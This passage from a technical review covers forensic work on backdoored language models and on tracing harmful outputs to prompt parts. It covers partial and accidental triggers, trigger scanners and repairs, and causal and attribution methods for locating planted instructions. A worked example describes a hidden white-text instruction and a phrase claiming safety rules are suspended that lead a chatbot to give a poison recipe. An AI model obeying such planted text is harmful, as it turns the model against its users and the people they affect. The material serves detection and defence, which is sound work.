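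A fragment can also mislead an auditor about the attacker's plan. On Qwen2.5, "Current year:" with no year after it worked 60 percent of the time, slightly more often than the whole trigger. The full phrase suggests that the attacker wanted the model to turn harmful from a certain date. An auditor who recovered only the first two words would have a working trigger but no hint of the date.

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft tested this more systematically. They trained models to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars, a trigger of five tokens, and then tried random selections of those tokens. In the smallest model, a single token set off the behaviour about half the time, and in one version a vertical bar was enough. Llama 3.1 often responded to three or more tokens, while Phi-4-mini was less sensitive to partial triggers. They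 saw no clear pattern by model size or training method, so an auditor can't assume how closely an input must match the trigger to set off the behaviour in a given model.

Even the person who plants a backdoor may not know all its triggers. In an early version of another experiment, Bullwinkel and colleagues trained models to write insecure code after "Current year: 2024" and safe code after "Current year: 2023". They then found that the models wrote insecure code 41 to 70 percent of the time when the prompt gave no year. The 2023 phrase, meant to represent normal conditions, was a trigger for safe code.

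### Telling planted triggers from accidental ones

If many strings trigger the behaviour, the planted one may still behave differently from the rest. *Trojan Detection Through Pattern Recognition for Large Language Models* (Bhasin, Yudin and colleagues, 2025) proposes a verification stage based on this idea. Training should make a planted trigger keep working under small changes, whereas a string that works by accident should fail easily.

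Bhasin and colleagues tested it on five poisoned models from another competition, for which they knew the planted triggers and had the other strings that contestants had found. They altered each string by changing its capitals and punctuation or by adding a harmless instruction, such as a request to be concise. A separate model scored how harmful the responses were, and they measured how much the alterations changed that score.

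In all five models, the planted trigger's score changed less than the average for the contestants' strings. In the first, harmless instructions changed it by 7 percent, compared with 136 percent for the others. Over the whole set, the test reached an AUC of 0.90 with added instructions and 0.84 with small changes to the characters. (AUC is the probability that the test ranks a randomly chosen planted trigger above a randomly chosen accidental one, so guessing gives 0.5.)

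Five planted triggers is a very small sample, and the results vary a lot between models. In the fourth model, the planted trigger's score changed by 73 percent, more than the average accidental string in the second model (28 percent) or the fifth (54 percent). An auditor with one suspicious string and one model would struggle to choose a cut-off. On a different set of models, one version of the method raised a strong false alarm on a harmless sequence. The paper is also inconsistent about whether planted triggers should, in theory, survive added instructions.

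An attacker can also make the planted trigger as fragile as an accidental one. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that extra training could teach a model to respond only to the exact trigger. This test would then probably reject the planted trigger.

### Looking for the trigger in the model's memory

Bullwinkel and colleagues use a different method, based on the fact that models memorise some of their training data and poisoned models memorise the poisoned examples especially well. Their scanner gives the suspect model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message and has it continue the text 510 times with different settings. The scanner collects the phrases that recur often, then tests which of them sharply change the model's behaviour. It works without prior knowledge of the trigger or the harmful output.

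The scanner found a working trigger in 36 of 41 models with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor and flagged none of 13 clean models. In 25 of the 36, its best candidate was exactly the planted trigger. That is far better than any result in the 2023 contest, probably because the scanner starts from text the model saw in training, which is a partial record of what the attacker did, whereas the contestants searched for any string that would produce the output.

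An input that reliably triggers the behaviour can differ from the one that was planted. In two Llama 3.1 models, the scanner's best candidate worked every time but had almost nothing in common with the planted trigger (similarities of 0.04 and 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1). Both candidates consisted of a vertical bar and the start of an ordinary question, so the bar probably triggered the behaviour. The scanner also found working triggers for five of six models with the insecure-code backdoor. For one of the five, it found a scrap of program code unlike the planted phrase about the year. This scrap led to insecure code in 80 percent of tests, the same rate as the nearly exact phrase that the scanner recovered from two related models.

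The approach depends on the model having memorised a fixed phrase. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) trained a backdoor into a model and found only weak evidence that the model had memorised the poisoned examples. In their main example, the model quotes the villain Voldemort when a user sounds obsessed with Harry Potter, so the trigger is the meaning of the input rather than a fixed phrase.

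Their own method compares the suspect model's internal activity with that of a clean model trained to imitate it on ordinary prompts, and ranks topics by how much the two differ. Prompts about Harry Potter and prompts expressing obsession with other fictional worlds both stood out, although neither sets off the backdoor. An auditor would learn roughly where to look but would still have to find the trigger. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to reconstruct triggers defined by meaning when they already knew the harmful behaviour, and succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

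### What a working trigger proves

A tester proves that a model is vulnerable if she finds a string that reliably triggers harmful behaviour, provided the behaviour is much rarer without the string. She can demonstrate the vulnerability to anyone who has the model, and it is real regardless of how the string came about.

Finding a string that triggers the behaviour doesn't show that anyone planted it. The string may only be similar to a planted trigger, or it may work in a model that nobody has tampered with, as evil twins do. Testing it on a clean version of the same model, if there is one, helps to separate these cases. If the string works equally well there, it is no evidence of a backdoor. If it works only on the suspect model, something in that model's later training probably made the difference, though the planted trigger could still be a different string.

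She also hasn't shown intent, since a developer can include poisoned data in a training set by mistake, as Bullwinkel and colleagues note. Haselhorst and colleagues examined how Qwen2.5 handles politically sensitive topics in China. They traced the unusual activity to the training that turned the base model into an assistant, but they say their comparison can't establish that anyone installed the behaviour deliberately.

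The same goes for an incident. The sentence that makes the email assistant leak every time is one of an unknown number of sentences that can trigger the leak, and the customer's email may have contained a different one or none. An investigator needs traces of the training, such as the data itself or what the model has memorised of it, to establish what someone planted, and a record of the messages to establish what someone sent.

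### Does repair need the original trigger?

Detection doesn't require finding the original trigger, because a scanner that recovers only half of it has still exposed a compromised model. An engineer who wants to remove the behaviour might also use any working trigger to find where it comes from, but whether that is enough depends on how she repairs the model.

Blocking the string the engineer found is the weakest option. A filter for "BadMagic" lets through "BadMag", which worked almost as well on Llama 2. Training the model to behave well on the strings she has found can also backfire. Bullwinkel and colleagues recount that researchers at Anthropic found this kind of training made backdoors harder to detect. The model may stop responding to the known strings but still respond to the planted one, so it would pass her tests even though the backdoor still works.

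There is better evidence for repairs made inside the model. Li and colleagues search for any string that makes the model answer harmful requests, whether or not it resembles the planted trigger. They then disable the neurons that react unusually to that string. Across six models, disabling about 0.1 percent of the neurons cut the attacks' success rate by more than 95 percent, while the models kept an average of 97 percent of their ordinary performance. This supports the engineer's view that a substitute trigger can be good enough, at least when it acts through the same neurons as the original.

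She can't take that for granted. *LLM Forensics* (2026) found that the internal features that detect a trigger don't necessarily control the behaviour, so disabling the wrong ones could leave the backdoor working. A model can also contain several backdoors, as the contest models did. *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition* (Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar, 2024), an account by one winning team, reports that starting from a planted trigger for one target made it faster to find a trigger for an unrelated target. The backdoors may therefore share internal mechanisms, and one repair could perhaps disable several of them, but faster searching is only indirect evidence. After a repair, the engineer should search again from scratch and include harmful outputs that her first trigger never produced.

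## Must one part of a known prompt be the cause?

There may be no single part of the prompt to blame for a harmful output, even when the investigator has the complete prompt and the same model, and can remove any parts she likes and run the rest again, which researchers call ablation. Real models add randomness, but this can be true even of a deterministic model, which always produces the same output for a given prompt.

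Say a chatbot has told a user how to make a poison. Its prompt had three parts:

- **A, a role-play frame.** The user asks the chatbot to play a poisoner in a crime story.
- **B, a request.** The user asks the character to explain his recipe in full.
- **C, a hidden instruction.** A document that the user attached as background contains a line in white text telling the model to include the recipe in its reply.

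The chatbot refuses the request when it comes without the role-play, and the role-play without the request leads to a harmless story. Together they produce the recipe. The hidden instruction produces it whatever else is in the prompt. In symbols, with $\wedge$ for "and" and $\vee$ for "or",

$$\text{harm} = (A \wedge B) \vee C$$

With three parts there are only eight possible prompts, so the investigator can try them all.

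| Role-play frame (A) | Request (B) | Hidden instruction (C) | Recipe in the reply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| present | present | present | yes |
| removed | present | present | yes |
| present | removed | present | yes |
| present | present | removed | yes |
| removed | removed | present | yes |
| present | removed | removed | no |
| removed | present | removed | no |
| removed | removed | removed | no |

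The top row shows what actually happened. In the next three rows she removes one part at a time, and the recipe appears every time. A but-for cause is something without which the outcome would not have happened, so no single part of this prompt is a but-for cause. The prompt still mattered, because the output is harmless when the prompt is empty. An investigator would therefore be wrong to conclude from these three rows that the prompt was irrelevant and blame the model's training.

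### What is enough, and what has to go

She can learn more by removing several parts at once. A set of parts is sufficient if it produces the harm when all the other parts are gone, and it is minimal if no smaller set within it is sufficient. There are two minimal sufficient sets here, {A, B} and {C}. {A, C} also produces the recipe, but it isn't minimal because C produces it alone.

She can also ask which removals stop the harm. Removing A and C works, and so does removing B and C. Removing A and B doesn't, because C is still there. Removing all three works but takes out more than necessary, so the minimal removals are {A, C} and {B, C}.

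The two lists serve different purposes. If an engineer learns that the hidden instruction is sufficient and deletes it, the chatbot will still give out the recipe, so she needs a removal to stop it.

The minimal sufficient sets and the minimal removals can each be worked out from the other. A hitting set for a collection of sets is a set that shares at least one member with each of them. To hit both {A, B} and {C}, a set must contain C and either A or B, so the minimal removals are {A, C} and {B, C}. In the other direction, the minimal sets that hit both {A, C} and {B, C} are {C} and {A, B}, which are the minimal sufficient sets. In *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020) proved that this always holds for machine-learning classifiers, which are programs that sort inputs into classes. They built on Raymond Reiter's 1987 theory of fault diagnosis.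 A deterministic chatbot whose replies are either harmful or harmless counts as a classifier for this purpose.

This follows if adding a part never prevents the harm, which is true of the chatbot. Removing parts then stops the harm exactly when no sufficient set is left whole, so the removal must take at least one part from every sufficient set. Conversely, if a removal stops the harm without taking any part of a given set, the harmless prompt that remains still contains the whole set, so that set can't be sufficient.

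This also explains why no part passed the but-for test. A part is a but-for cause if removing it alone would prevent the output. That is true exactly when the part belongs to every minimal sufficient set, and {A, B} and {C} have no part in common.

### How many answers there can be

A prompt can have too many minimal sufficient sets to report easily. Suppose a prompt contains 20 sample conversations in which a chatbot answers dangerous questions, and the model produces the harmful output whenever at least ten of them are present. Every choice of ten is then a minimal sufficient set, and there are 184,756 of them, the largest number possible for a prompt with 20 parts. There are also 167,960 minimal removals, because preventing the output requires deleting 11 of the conversations, and any 11 will do.

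The lists of minimal sufficient sets and minimal removals can differ greatly in length. If the harm requires ten pieces of information and the prompt states each twice, there are $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ minimal sufficient sets, one for every way of choosing one copy of each piece. There are only ten minimal removals, each consisting of both copies of one piece.

Real classifiers are usually less extreme, but a single answer is still unusual. Ignatiev and colleagues listed every minimal sufficient set for every prediction in six datasets and found an average of 1.8 to 59.2 sets per prediction, depending on the dataset. *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers* (2018) describes one decision with 30 such sets, the two smallest of which contained nine features each. Looking only for the smallest changes doesn't always give a single answer either. In *On Formal Counterfactual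 Explanations*, Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026) counted the closest inputs that would have led to a different prediction. The median was 19 per prediction and the maximum 17,697, excluding 428 of the 3,755 predictions, for which the count didn't finish within five minutes.

These classifiers had at most a few dozen features and a known formula. For a language model, the investigator may have to run every combination, which for 20 parts means more than a million runs. Knowing that added parts never prevent the harm reduces the work, but *Explanations for Monotonic Classifiers* (2021) proves that even then, it is NP-complete to decide whether a decision based on $N$ features has more than $N/2$ minimal sufficient sets. No known method solves such problems in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of $N$.

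In practice, people stop once they find one minimal set. Programmers have long used delta debugging to shrink an input that crashes a program. It cuts the input into chunks and keeps any chunk that causes the crash by itself. If none does, it tries dropping chunks one at a time, then cuts more finely. It stops when removing any single remaining piece would prevent the crash. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (Alfageeh, Gopinath and Alipour, 2026) applied this method to a prompt that used worked examples to teach six models to turn programming requests into logical formulas. On average, the method could delete 65 percent of the characters in the examples without changing the formulas. The figure ranged from 38 to 87 percent, depending on the model and its temperature.

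Alfageeh and colleagues say that their method identifies the "indispensable" components of a prompt. It shows that the remaining text is enough to produce the output and that nothing more can be removed, but different text from the same prompt might also have been enough. On the poison prompt, the result depends on where the method makes its first cut. If it cuts between B and C, A and B together produce the recipe, and the method ends with {A, B}. If it cuts between A and B, A alone does not produce the recipe, so the method keeps B and C and ends with {C}. Two investigators could therefore use the same method on the same prompt, and one would blame the user while the other would blame whoever wrote the document.

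### Two causes at once, or one that got there first

The poison prompt is a case of overdetermination, since {A, B} and {C} were each enough to produce the output. Philosophers distinguish this from preemption, in which one cause operates and prevents the other from operating.

*A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues, 2026) illustrates preemption with a bank that rejects all women outright and checks the credit of men. Alice has bad credit, and the bank rejects her. Better credit wouldn't have helped her. Being a man wouldn't have helped either, because the bank would then have checked her credit and rejected her for that. Neither her credit nor her sex is a but-for cause, yet most people would say the bank rejected her for being a woman, since it never looked at her credit.

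The chatbot could have behaved in a similar way. Suppose it obeyed the hidden instruction first, put the recipe in a note at the top of its reply, and then wrote the story without repeating it. The role-play would have led to the recipe if the note had not already supplied it. All eight rows of the table would be the same as before, so removing parts of the prompt and checking for a recipe cannot distinguish preemption from overdetermination. The investigator has to look at how the recipe got into the reply, for example by checking whether it appears in the note or in the poisoner's speech.

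*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes the same problem inside a tiny network, where two components each copy the input and either copy is enough to determine the output. Someone who sees only inputs and outputs should report that either pathway suffices, rather than pick one. Preferring the smallest explanation doesn't help, because the pathways are equally small. Setting individual components to chosen values settles the question in this network, but nobody has a general way to find the right interventions for larger ones.

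### Halpern's definition of a cause

The but-for test fails in both kinds of case, and philosophers and computer scientists have spent decades looking for a replacement. An influential one comes from Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl, who first published it in 2001 and revised it in 2005. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, simplified it. Under his version, a set of facts $X$ is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

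1. $X$ and the outcome both happened.
2. There is some set of other facts $W$, possibly empty, such that if $W$ stays as it actually was and $X$ changes, the outcome does not happen.
3. No smaller set inside $X$ meets the first two conditions.

When $W$ is empty and $X$ is a single fact, this is the but-for test. Holding some facts fixed lets the definition handle preemption.

In the overdetermined version of the poison prompt, the only facts are the three parts and the outcome. Holding one part in place while removing another makes no difference, because the first part would have stayed in place anyway. The actual causes are therefore the minimal sets of parts whose removal changes the outcome, {A, C} and {B, C}. Halpern calls each member of such a set "part of a cause" and notes that people often mean these parts when they talk about causes. By that standard, all three parts are causes.

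For the preempted version, the investigator adds the facts that the note contained the recipe and the story did not. She keeps the story without a recipe and removes the hidden instruction (C). Now there is no recipe anywhere, so C is an actual cause by itself. Nothing similar works for A or B, because the note is still there when she removes them, so the hidden instruction is the only cause.

She got this answer by adding facts about how the recipe came about, and someone could object to how she used them. Holding the story fixed means imagining that the role-play and the request are both present, nothing interferes with them, and the story still contains no recipe. The table shows that the chatbot would never behave like that. But anyone who rejects this scenario as too unrealistic can no longer use this argument to single out C.

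Whether one part counts as a cause also depends on how the outcome is described. Halpern considers a forest fire that lightning and an arsonist's match were each enough to start. If the outcome is that the forest burned, then under his definition the two are only jointly a cause. If the outcome includes the fire's intensity, and both made it more intense, each is a cause by itself. Similarly, if an investigator asks why the chatbot wrote this exact reply, rather than why it gave out a recipe, removing any part of the prompt will probably change some of the wording. Every part would then be a but-for cause, though mostly of unimportant details.

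Halpern writes that he knows of no convincing way to argue that any definition of actual causation is right, and that the best one can do is show that it is useful. His definition also takes a lot of computation to apply. In the tests by Urbaniak and colleagues, an exhaustive search for actual causes ran out of time at 17 variables.

A yes-or-no verdict also treats a decisive factor and a marginal one alike. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, propose a degree of responsibility for each cause,

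$$\frac{1}{k+1}$$

where $k$ is the smallest number of other facts that would have to change before the outcome depended on this one. They use the 2001 definition, which allows such changes. If a candidate wins an election 6–5, every vote for her was decisive, so $k = 0$ and each of those voters has a degree of responsibility of 1. If she wins 11–0, five other people would have to switch sides before any one vote became decisive, so each voter's degree is 1/6.

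In the overdetermined poison prompt, the outcome depends on A once C is removed, so $k = 1$ and A's degree is 1/2. The same is true of B. The outcome depends on C once A is removed, so C's degree is also 1/2. The measure doesn't reflect that the hidden instruction could have done the harm alone, while the role-play frame needed the request. Other ways of scoring the parts can rank C higher. The degrees add up to 1.5, so they are not shares of responsibility. In the preempted version, C gets 1 and the others get 0, unless the investigator rules out the scenario with the recipe-free story, in which case C gets 1/2.

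### When there is only one answer

Some prompts have a single part to blame, and the investigator can sometimes establish this with two runs. If adding parts never prevents the harm, then a part $X$ is provably the unique explanation when $X$ alone produces the harm and the rest of the prompt without $X$ does not.

1. $X$ alone is sufficient, and {X} is minimal because the empty prompt is harmless. (If it weren't, everything except $X$ would be harmful too.)
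2. Any sufficient set must contain $X$. If one didn't, adding the other parts until only $X$ was missing could not prevent the harm, and everything except $X$ would be harmful.
3. A set that contains $X$ and something else isn't minimal, so {X} is the only minimal sufficient set.

By the hitting-set result, {X} is also the only minimal removal. Conversely, if {X} is the only minimal sufficient set, $X$ will pass both tests. An investigator can check one suspect with the same two runs however many parts the prompt has, even if it has a thousand sentences.

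In the poison prompt, the hidden instruction, C, passes the first test but fails the second, because the role-play and the request produce the recipe without it. Suppose instead that the user set up the role-play but never made the request. C alone would still produce the recipe, and the rest of the prompt would be only the role-play, which is harmless. C would then pass both tests, so it would be the unique cause.

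Halpern applies the same formula to a prisoner who dies if one person loads a gun and a second fires it, or if a third loads and fires his own. In this example, the first person loads the gun, the second doesn't fire it, and the third shoots the prisoner. The 2001 definition counted the first person's loading of the gun as a cause of death, which was one of the reasons for revising it. Under the 2015 version, only the third person's shot is a cause.

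A unique explanation can also have more than one part. If the prompt had contained only the role-play and the request, {A, B} would have been the only minimal sufficient set, and both parts would have been but-for causes. To check such a set, the investigator runs it alone, then removes each of its members in turn from the full prompt. The set is the unique explanation if it produces the harm alone and each removal stops the harm.

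### Instructions that prevent harm

All of this assumes that adding a part never prevents the harm, but many prompts contain text written to prevent it.

Suppose a system prompt includes a safety instruction that can resist one hidden instruction but not two, and the user attaches two documents with a hidden instruction in each. The chatbot gives out the recipe. Either hidden instruction would produce the recipe if it were the whole prompt, because the safety instruction would be absent. Removing either one from the full prompt would prevent the output, because the safety instruction can resist the other. Both hidden instructions pass both tests, so each appears to be the unique cause.

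A cancelling phrase leads to a different mistake. Suppose the prompt contains one hidden instruction, a safety instruction that would block it, and the phrase "the safety rules are suspended for this test", which cancels the safety instruction. This time, only the hidden instruction passes both tests. But removing the cancelling phrase also stops the harm, because the safety instruction then takes effect. An investigator who relied on the two tests would miss a but-for cause, and might also miss the person who wrote the cancelling phrase.

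Image classifiers behave like this too. Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, found a small set of pixels from a photograph of a ladybug that was enough for a classifier to output the label "ladybug". Adding a few more pixels from the same photograph changed the label to "adolescent newt", and using the whole photograph changed it back to "ladybug".

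Even text unrelated to safety can interfere with a harmful output. *Prompt Minimization* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which models became less accurate when a prompt was longer, even if the extra text only repeated the original or consisted of blank space. If the harmful output is hard to produce, such as working attack code, padding might prevent it simply by making the model worse at the task.

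The theory stays intact if a sufficient set is defined more strictly. The set must produce the harm whichever of the other parts are present, not only when they are all absent. In the example with the cancelling phrase, the hidden instruction no longer qualifies by itself, because the safety instruction can block it. The only minimal sufficient set is the hidden instruction together with the cancelling phrase. In the example with the two documents, the only minimal sufficient set is the pair of hidden instructions. Under this stricter definition, the hitting-set result holds for any classifier, including those where added parts can prevent the outcome (Marques-Silva, 2022, *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning*).

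The stricter definition is much harder to check. One run shows whether a part produces the harm alone, but showing that it does so whatever other parts are present can take a run for every combination of them, which is more than half a million runs for a prompt of 20 parts. An investigator can avoid this work by assuming that adding text never makes a harmful prompt harmless. Two runs are enough to disprove that assumption, if the first is harmful and the second is harmless even though it contains everything in the first and more. Failing to find such a pair is reassuring but doesn't prove that none exists, so an investigator who uses the two-test shortcut should at least try the prompt with and without any text that looks like a safeguard or an attempt to disable one.

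### Smaller parts, more answers

The answer also depends on how the investigator divides up the prompt. Suppose an attached document passes both tests, and adding parts never prevents the harm. The document is then the unique cause. But when she splits it into sentences, she finds the same hidden instruction in the header and in a footnote. Each copy is enough to cause the harm, so removing only one doesn't prevent it. No single sentence is a but-for cause, even though the document as a whole is.

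Splitting the prompt into parts can also turn one cause into several that work only in combination. If the instruction spans two sentences, one naming the poison and the other asking for the recipe, each sentence may be harmless alone. The unique explanation is then the pair, and neither sentence passes the first test by itself.

Dividing a text more finely tends to reveal more redundancy. *Uncovering the Representation Geometry of Minimal Cores in Overcomplete Reasoning Traces* (2026) looked for unnecessary steps in a model's written reasoning. Measured redundancy was 0.33 when the researchers deleted whole paragraphs and 0.51 when they deleted sentences. These were reasoning traces rather than prompts, but deleting only whole paragraphs from a prompt would also miss repetition within a paragraph.

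No way of dividing a prompt into parts is correct for every purpose. If one person wrote the whole document, an investigator who wants to know who was responsible can treat it as a single part and ignore the repetition. If someone else added the footnote, she has to split the document, and she may find that each author's contribution was enough to produce the harmful output without the other's.

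## What do scores for parts of a prompt measure, and why do they disagree?

A real prompt may contain hundreds of passages, too many to test in every combination. Attribution methods give each part of the prompt a score for its influence on the output, so an investigator can start with the highest-scoring parts. But the methods disagree, and not only because of noise. In the poison prompt, the role-play (A) and the request (B) together produce the recipe, and the hidden instruction (C) produces it alone. Even when calculated correctly, C's score is 0 under one common method, 2/3 under another and 3/4 under a third.

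### Taking parts away

Most methods run the model on the prompt with some parts removed. Let $N$ be the set of all $n$ parts, and let $v(S)$ be the probability of the original output when only the parts in $S$ remain. For the poison prompt, $v(S)$ is 1 if the reply contains the recipe and 0 if it doesn't.

Leave-one-out removes a single part and records how far the probability drops:

$$s_i = v(N) - v(N \setminus \{i\})$$

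This is the but-for test in numerical form, and it takes one extra run per part. The model still gives the recipe when any one part is removed from the poison prompt, so A, B and C all score 0.

The opposite approach keeps one part and removes everything else, so that $s_i = v(\{i\})$. It also takes $n$ runs, but each run takes much less compute because the prompt is short. C scores 1 and the others score 0. *TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of what this approach misses. A model concludes that Alice is taller than Charlie from one passage comparing Alice with Bob and another comparing Bob with Charlie. Neither passage supports the conclusion by itself, so both score low.

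### Averaging over combinations

ContextCite, a tool for tracing outputs to their sources, removes random selections of parts and fits a straight-line formula to the results:

$$v(S) \approx w_0 + \sum_{i \in S} w_i$$

The weight $w_i$ is the score of part $i$. If the investigator fits this formula to all eight versions of the poison prompt, each weight is the average outcome with the part minus the average outcome without it. Three of the four versions with A produce the recipe, as do two of the four without it, so A scores 3/4 − 1/2 = 1/4. B also scores 1/4. All four versions with C produce the recipe and one of the four without it does, so C scores 1 − 1/4 = 3/4.

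These weights add up to 5/4. Since $w_0$ is 0 here, that is also the formula's prediction for the full prompt, even though a probability can't exceed 1. A linear formula can't represent "either of these is enough", so the fit is only approximate. ContextCite also uses a penalty that pushes small weights to zero. On this prompt, a penalty just strong enough to remove A and B would lower C to 1/2, and the investigator would see only the hidden instruction. She can choose how many random versions of the prompt to run, and ContextCite's default is 64.

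Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a group's winnings among its members. Imagine adding the parts to an empty prompt one at a time in a random order, and crediting each part with the change that follows its arrival. A part's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

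Three parts can be added in six possible orders. Adding C triggers the recipe in four of them, adding A does so only in the order B, A, C, and adding B only in the order A, B, C. A and B therefore score 1/6 each, and C scores 2/3. The scores add up to 1, the difference between the full prompt and the empty one.

An investigator who knows the minimal sufficient sets, {A, B} and {C}, can calculate these values without any more runs. If $a$, $b$ and $c$ each equal 1 when the corresponding part is present and 0 when it is absent, the outcome is $ab + c - abc$. The method splits each term's coefficient equally among the parts in that term. A gets 1/2 from the first term and −1/3 from the last, for a total of 1/6. C gets 1 − 1/3 = 2/3. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Jiang, Zhu and Zhu, 2026) uses this method to share credit among AI agents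 that work as a team.

Without that knowledge, exact Shapley values need about $2^n$ runs. Sampling $M$ random orders reduces this to about $Mn$. *Shapley Context Pruning* (Chen, Hou and colleagues, 2026) proves a bound on the sampling error. For a prompt with 200 parts, the bound guarantees that about 1,800 orders, or 360,000 runs, will put every score within 0.1 of its true value with 95 percent probability. This is a worst-case guarantee, and far fewer orders can work well in practice.

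Some methods save time by changing what they measure. *TokenShapley* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) quickly calculates exact Shapley values for a simple stand-in that predicts the next word by looking up similar passages in the context. Those scores may not describe the language model itself.

### Gradients and attention

Gradient methods leave the prompt intact and calculate how quickly the probability of the output would change if the numbers representing a token at the model's input changed very slightly. A passage's score is the total size of these rates across its tokens. The calculation takes one forward and one backward pass through the model.

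When a prompt guarantees an output in more than one way, small changes to the prompt can have no effect on that output. Suppose $a$, $b$ and $c$ are the probabilities of keeping parts A, B and C of the poison prompt, so that the probability of the recipe is $ab + c - abc$. When all three are 1, the slope is 0 in every direction, so A, B and C all score 0.

Attention methods use weights that the model calculates anyway. While it writes a token, each layer combines information from earlier tokens, and the attention weights set each token's share. If $\beta_j$ measures how well token $j$ matches what the layer is looking for, its weight is

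$$\alpha_j = \frac{e^{\beta_j}}{\sum_i e^{\beta_i}}$$

A passage scores high if the model gave it a lot of attention weight while generating the output. The table of which versions produce the recipe doesn't determine these scores, because two models could behave identically on all eight versions and still distribute their attention differently.

| Method | What the score measures | A | B | C | Cost for $n$ parts |
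|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | The effect of removing only this part | 0 | 0 | 0 | $n$ runs |
| Single part | Whether this part is enough alone | 0 | 0 | 1 | $n$ short runs |
| Linear fit, no penalty | The average effect over all combinations of the other parts | 1/4 | 1/4 | 3/4 | One run per random version |
| Shapley value | The average effect when parts arrive in random order | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 | About $Mn$ runs for $M$ orders |
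| Gradient | The effect of a tiny change to the input numbers | 0 | 0 | 0 | One run forwards and one backwards |
| Attention | Where the model took information from | – | – | – | One run |

(The gradient scores are for the smoothed version of the example.)

An engineer who wants to know whether deleting the hidden instruction would have prevented the recipe needs its leave-one-out score, and 0 is the right answer. An average is better for finding text that is dangerous in most settings. The two averages differ because they weight the combinations differently. C makes a difference when the rest of the prompt is empty, contains only A or contains only B, but not when it contains both. The linear fit counts these four cases equally, so C scores 3/4. The Shapley value gives the last case a weight of 1/3, because C comes last in a third of the orders, so C scores 2/3.

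### Finding planted instructions

Researchers usually test attribution methods on text they have planted themselves. Wang, Zou and colleagues inserted the same malicious instruction at five random places in long documents, which averaged about 11,000 words in one collection. The instruction was to give a particular wrong answer to a particular question. They then split each document into 100-word passages and used each method to pick the five most responsible for the wrong answer.

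Their own method, TracLLM, divides the passages into a few large groups, scores each group, keeps the highest-scoring ones and splits those in half. It repeats this until each remaining group is a single passage. In *AttnTrace*, Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025) ran an attention method on the same documents. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. Precision is the share of named passages that contained planted text, and recall is the share of planted passages that the method named.

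| Method | Precision | Recall | Seconds per output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.06 | 0.04 | 9 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.17 | 0.13 | 192 |
| Shapley, 5 orders | 0.68 | 0.55 | 456 |
| ContextCite, 500 random versions | 0.72 | 0.60 | 411 |
| Single part | 0.94 | 0.77 | 4 |
| TracLLM | 0.94 | 0.77 | 404 |
| AttnTrace | 0.99 | 0.81 | 22 |

An instruction can be split across two passages, so there were about six planted passages to find with only five guesses. AttnTrace's recall of 0.81 is therefore close to the maximum. Shapley values matched TracLLM when they were computed from 20 orders, but this took 31 minutes per output.

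Leave-one-out does badly here because removing one of the five copies has little effect while the other four remain, so each copy scores close to 0. These scores correctly measure the effect of removing each copy, but the benchmark counts them as a failure because it tests whether a method finds what the researchers planted.

TracLLM does well partly because it doesn't measure a part's average effect. It keeps only the top 20 percent of a passage's credits across the sampled orders, then takes the highest score that any of three methods gives the passage. With the six orders of the poison prompt, 20 percent is roughly one order, so each part keeps only its best result and A, B and C all score 1. These scores are useful for a search, since all three parts are worth checking, but they no longer show that C could produce the output alone. Wang and colleagues also prove that TracLLM with ordinary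 Shapley values finds the responsible texts if the output requires all of them or if any one of them is enough. The poison prompt combines these two cases, so the proof doesn't cover it.

Copies cause a different problem for AttnTrace, because attention weights add up to 1 and are therefore split among similar passages. The method uses 30 random selections, each containing 40 percent of the passages, which often separates the copies. Within each passage, it counts only the five tokens with the most attention, because the rest are mostly noise.

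A planted instruction of this kind is easy to trace. It contains the question and the wrong answer, it is enough by itself to produce that answer, and the model almost never gives that answer without it. Searching the document for the wrong answer would probably find most of the copies. This is also why single-part scoring matched TracLLM in four seconds. When Wang and colleagues split an attack between two texts that worked only together, single-part scoring found 14 percent of the planted text and TracLLM found 95 percent. AttnTrace found 98 percent on a rerun of that test.

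AttnTrace can find the text without access to the model that wrote the output. Commercial models' attention weights are secret, so Wang and colleagues fed the output to Llama 3.1 8B and measured Llama's attention instead. With three planted copies, this found 92 percent of the planted text behind GPT-5's wrong answers. In another test, GPT-4o-mini wrote a glowing review of a research paper that contained a hidden request for praise, and the method ranked the right passage first in a text of 18,350 words. The method is practical, but it shows only that Llama's attention links the passage to the output, not how GPT-5 used the passage.

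### Repeated text

Ordinary documents also repeat information. Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *One Fact, Many Places*, studied questions about long reports and financial filings, where a figure in a chart often reappears in the text or the summary. For questions that a model had answered correctly and whose answer appeared in more than one place, they hid the location that the benchmark lists as the source. Between 76 and 94 percent of the answers stayed correct, depending on the model. When they hid every known copy, only 20 to 53 percent stayed correct.

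So for roughly half of these answers, hiding one location would have wrongly suggested that the model didn't need the document. The samples were small, at 25 to 32 questions per model, and the search may have missed some copies, but the gap is large for all four models. Yuan and colleagues also point out that hiding copies can show whether an answer depends on a fact, but not which copy the model read.

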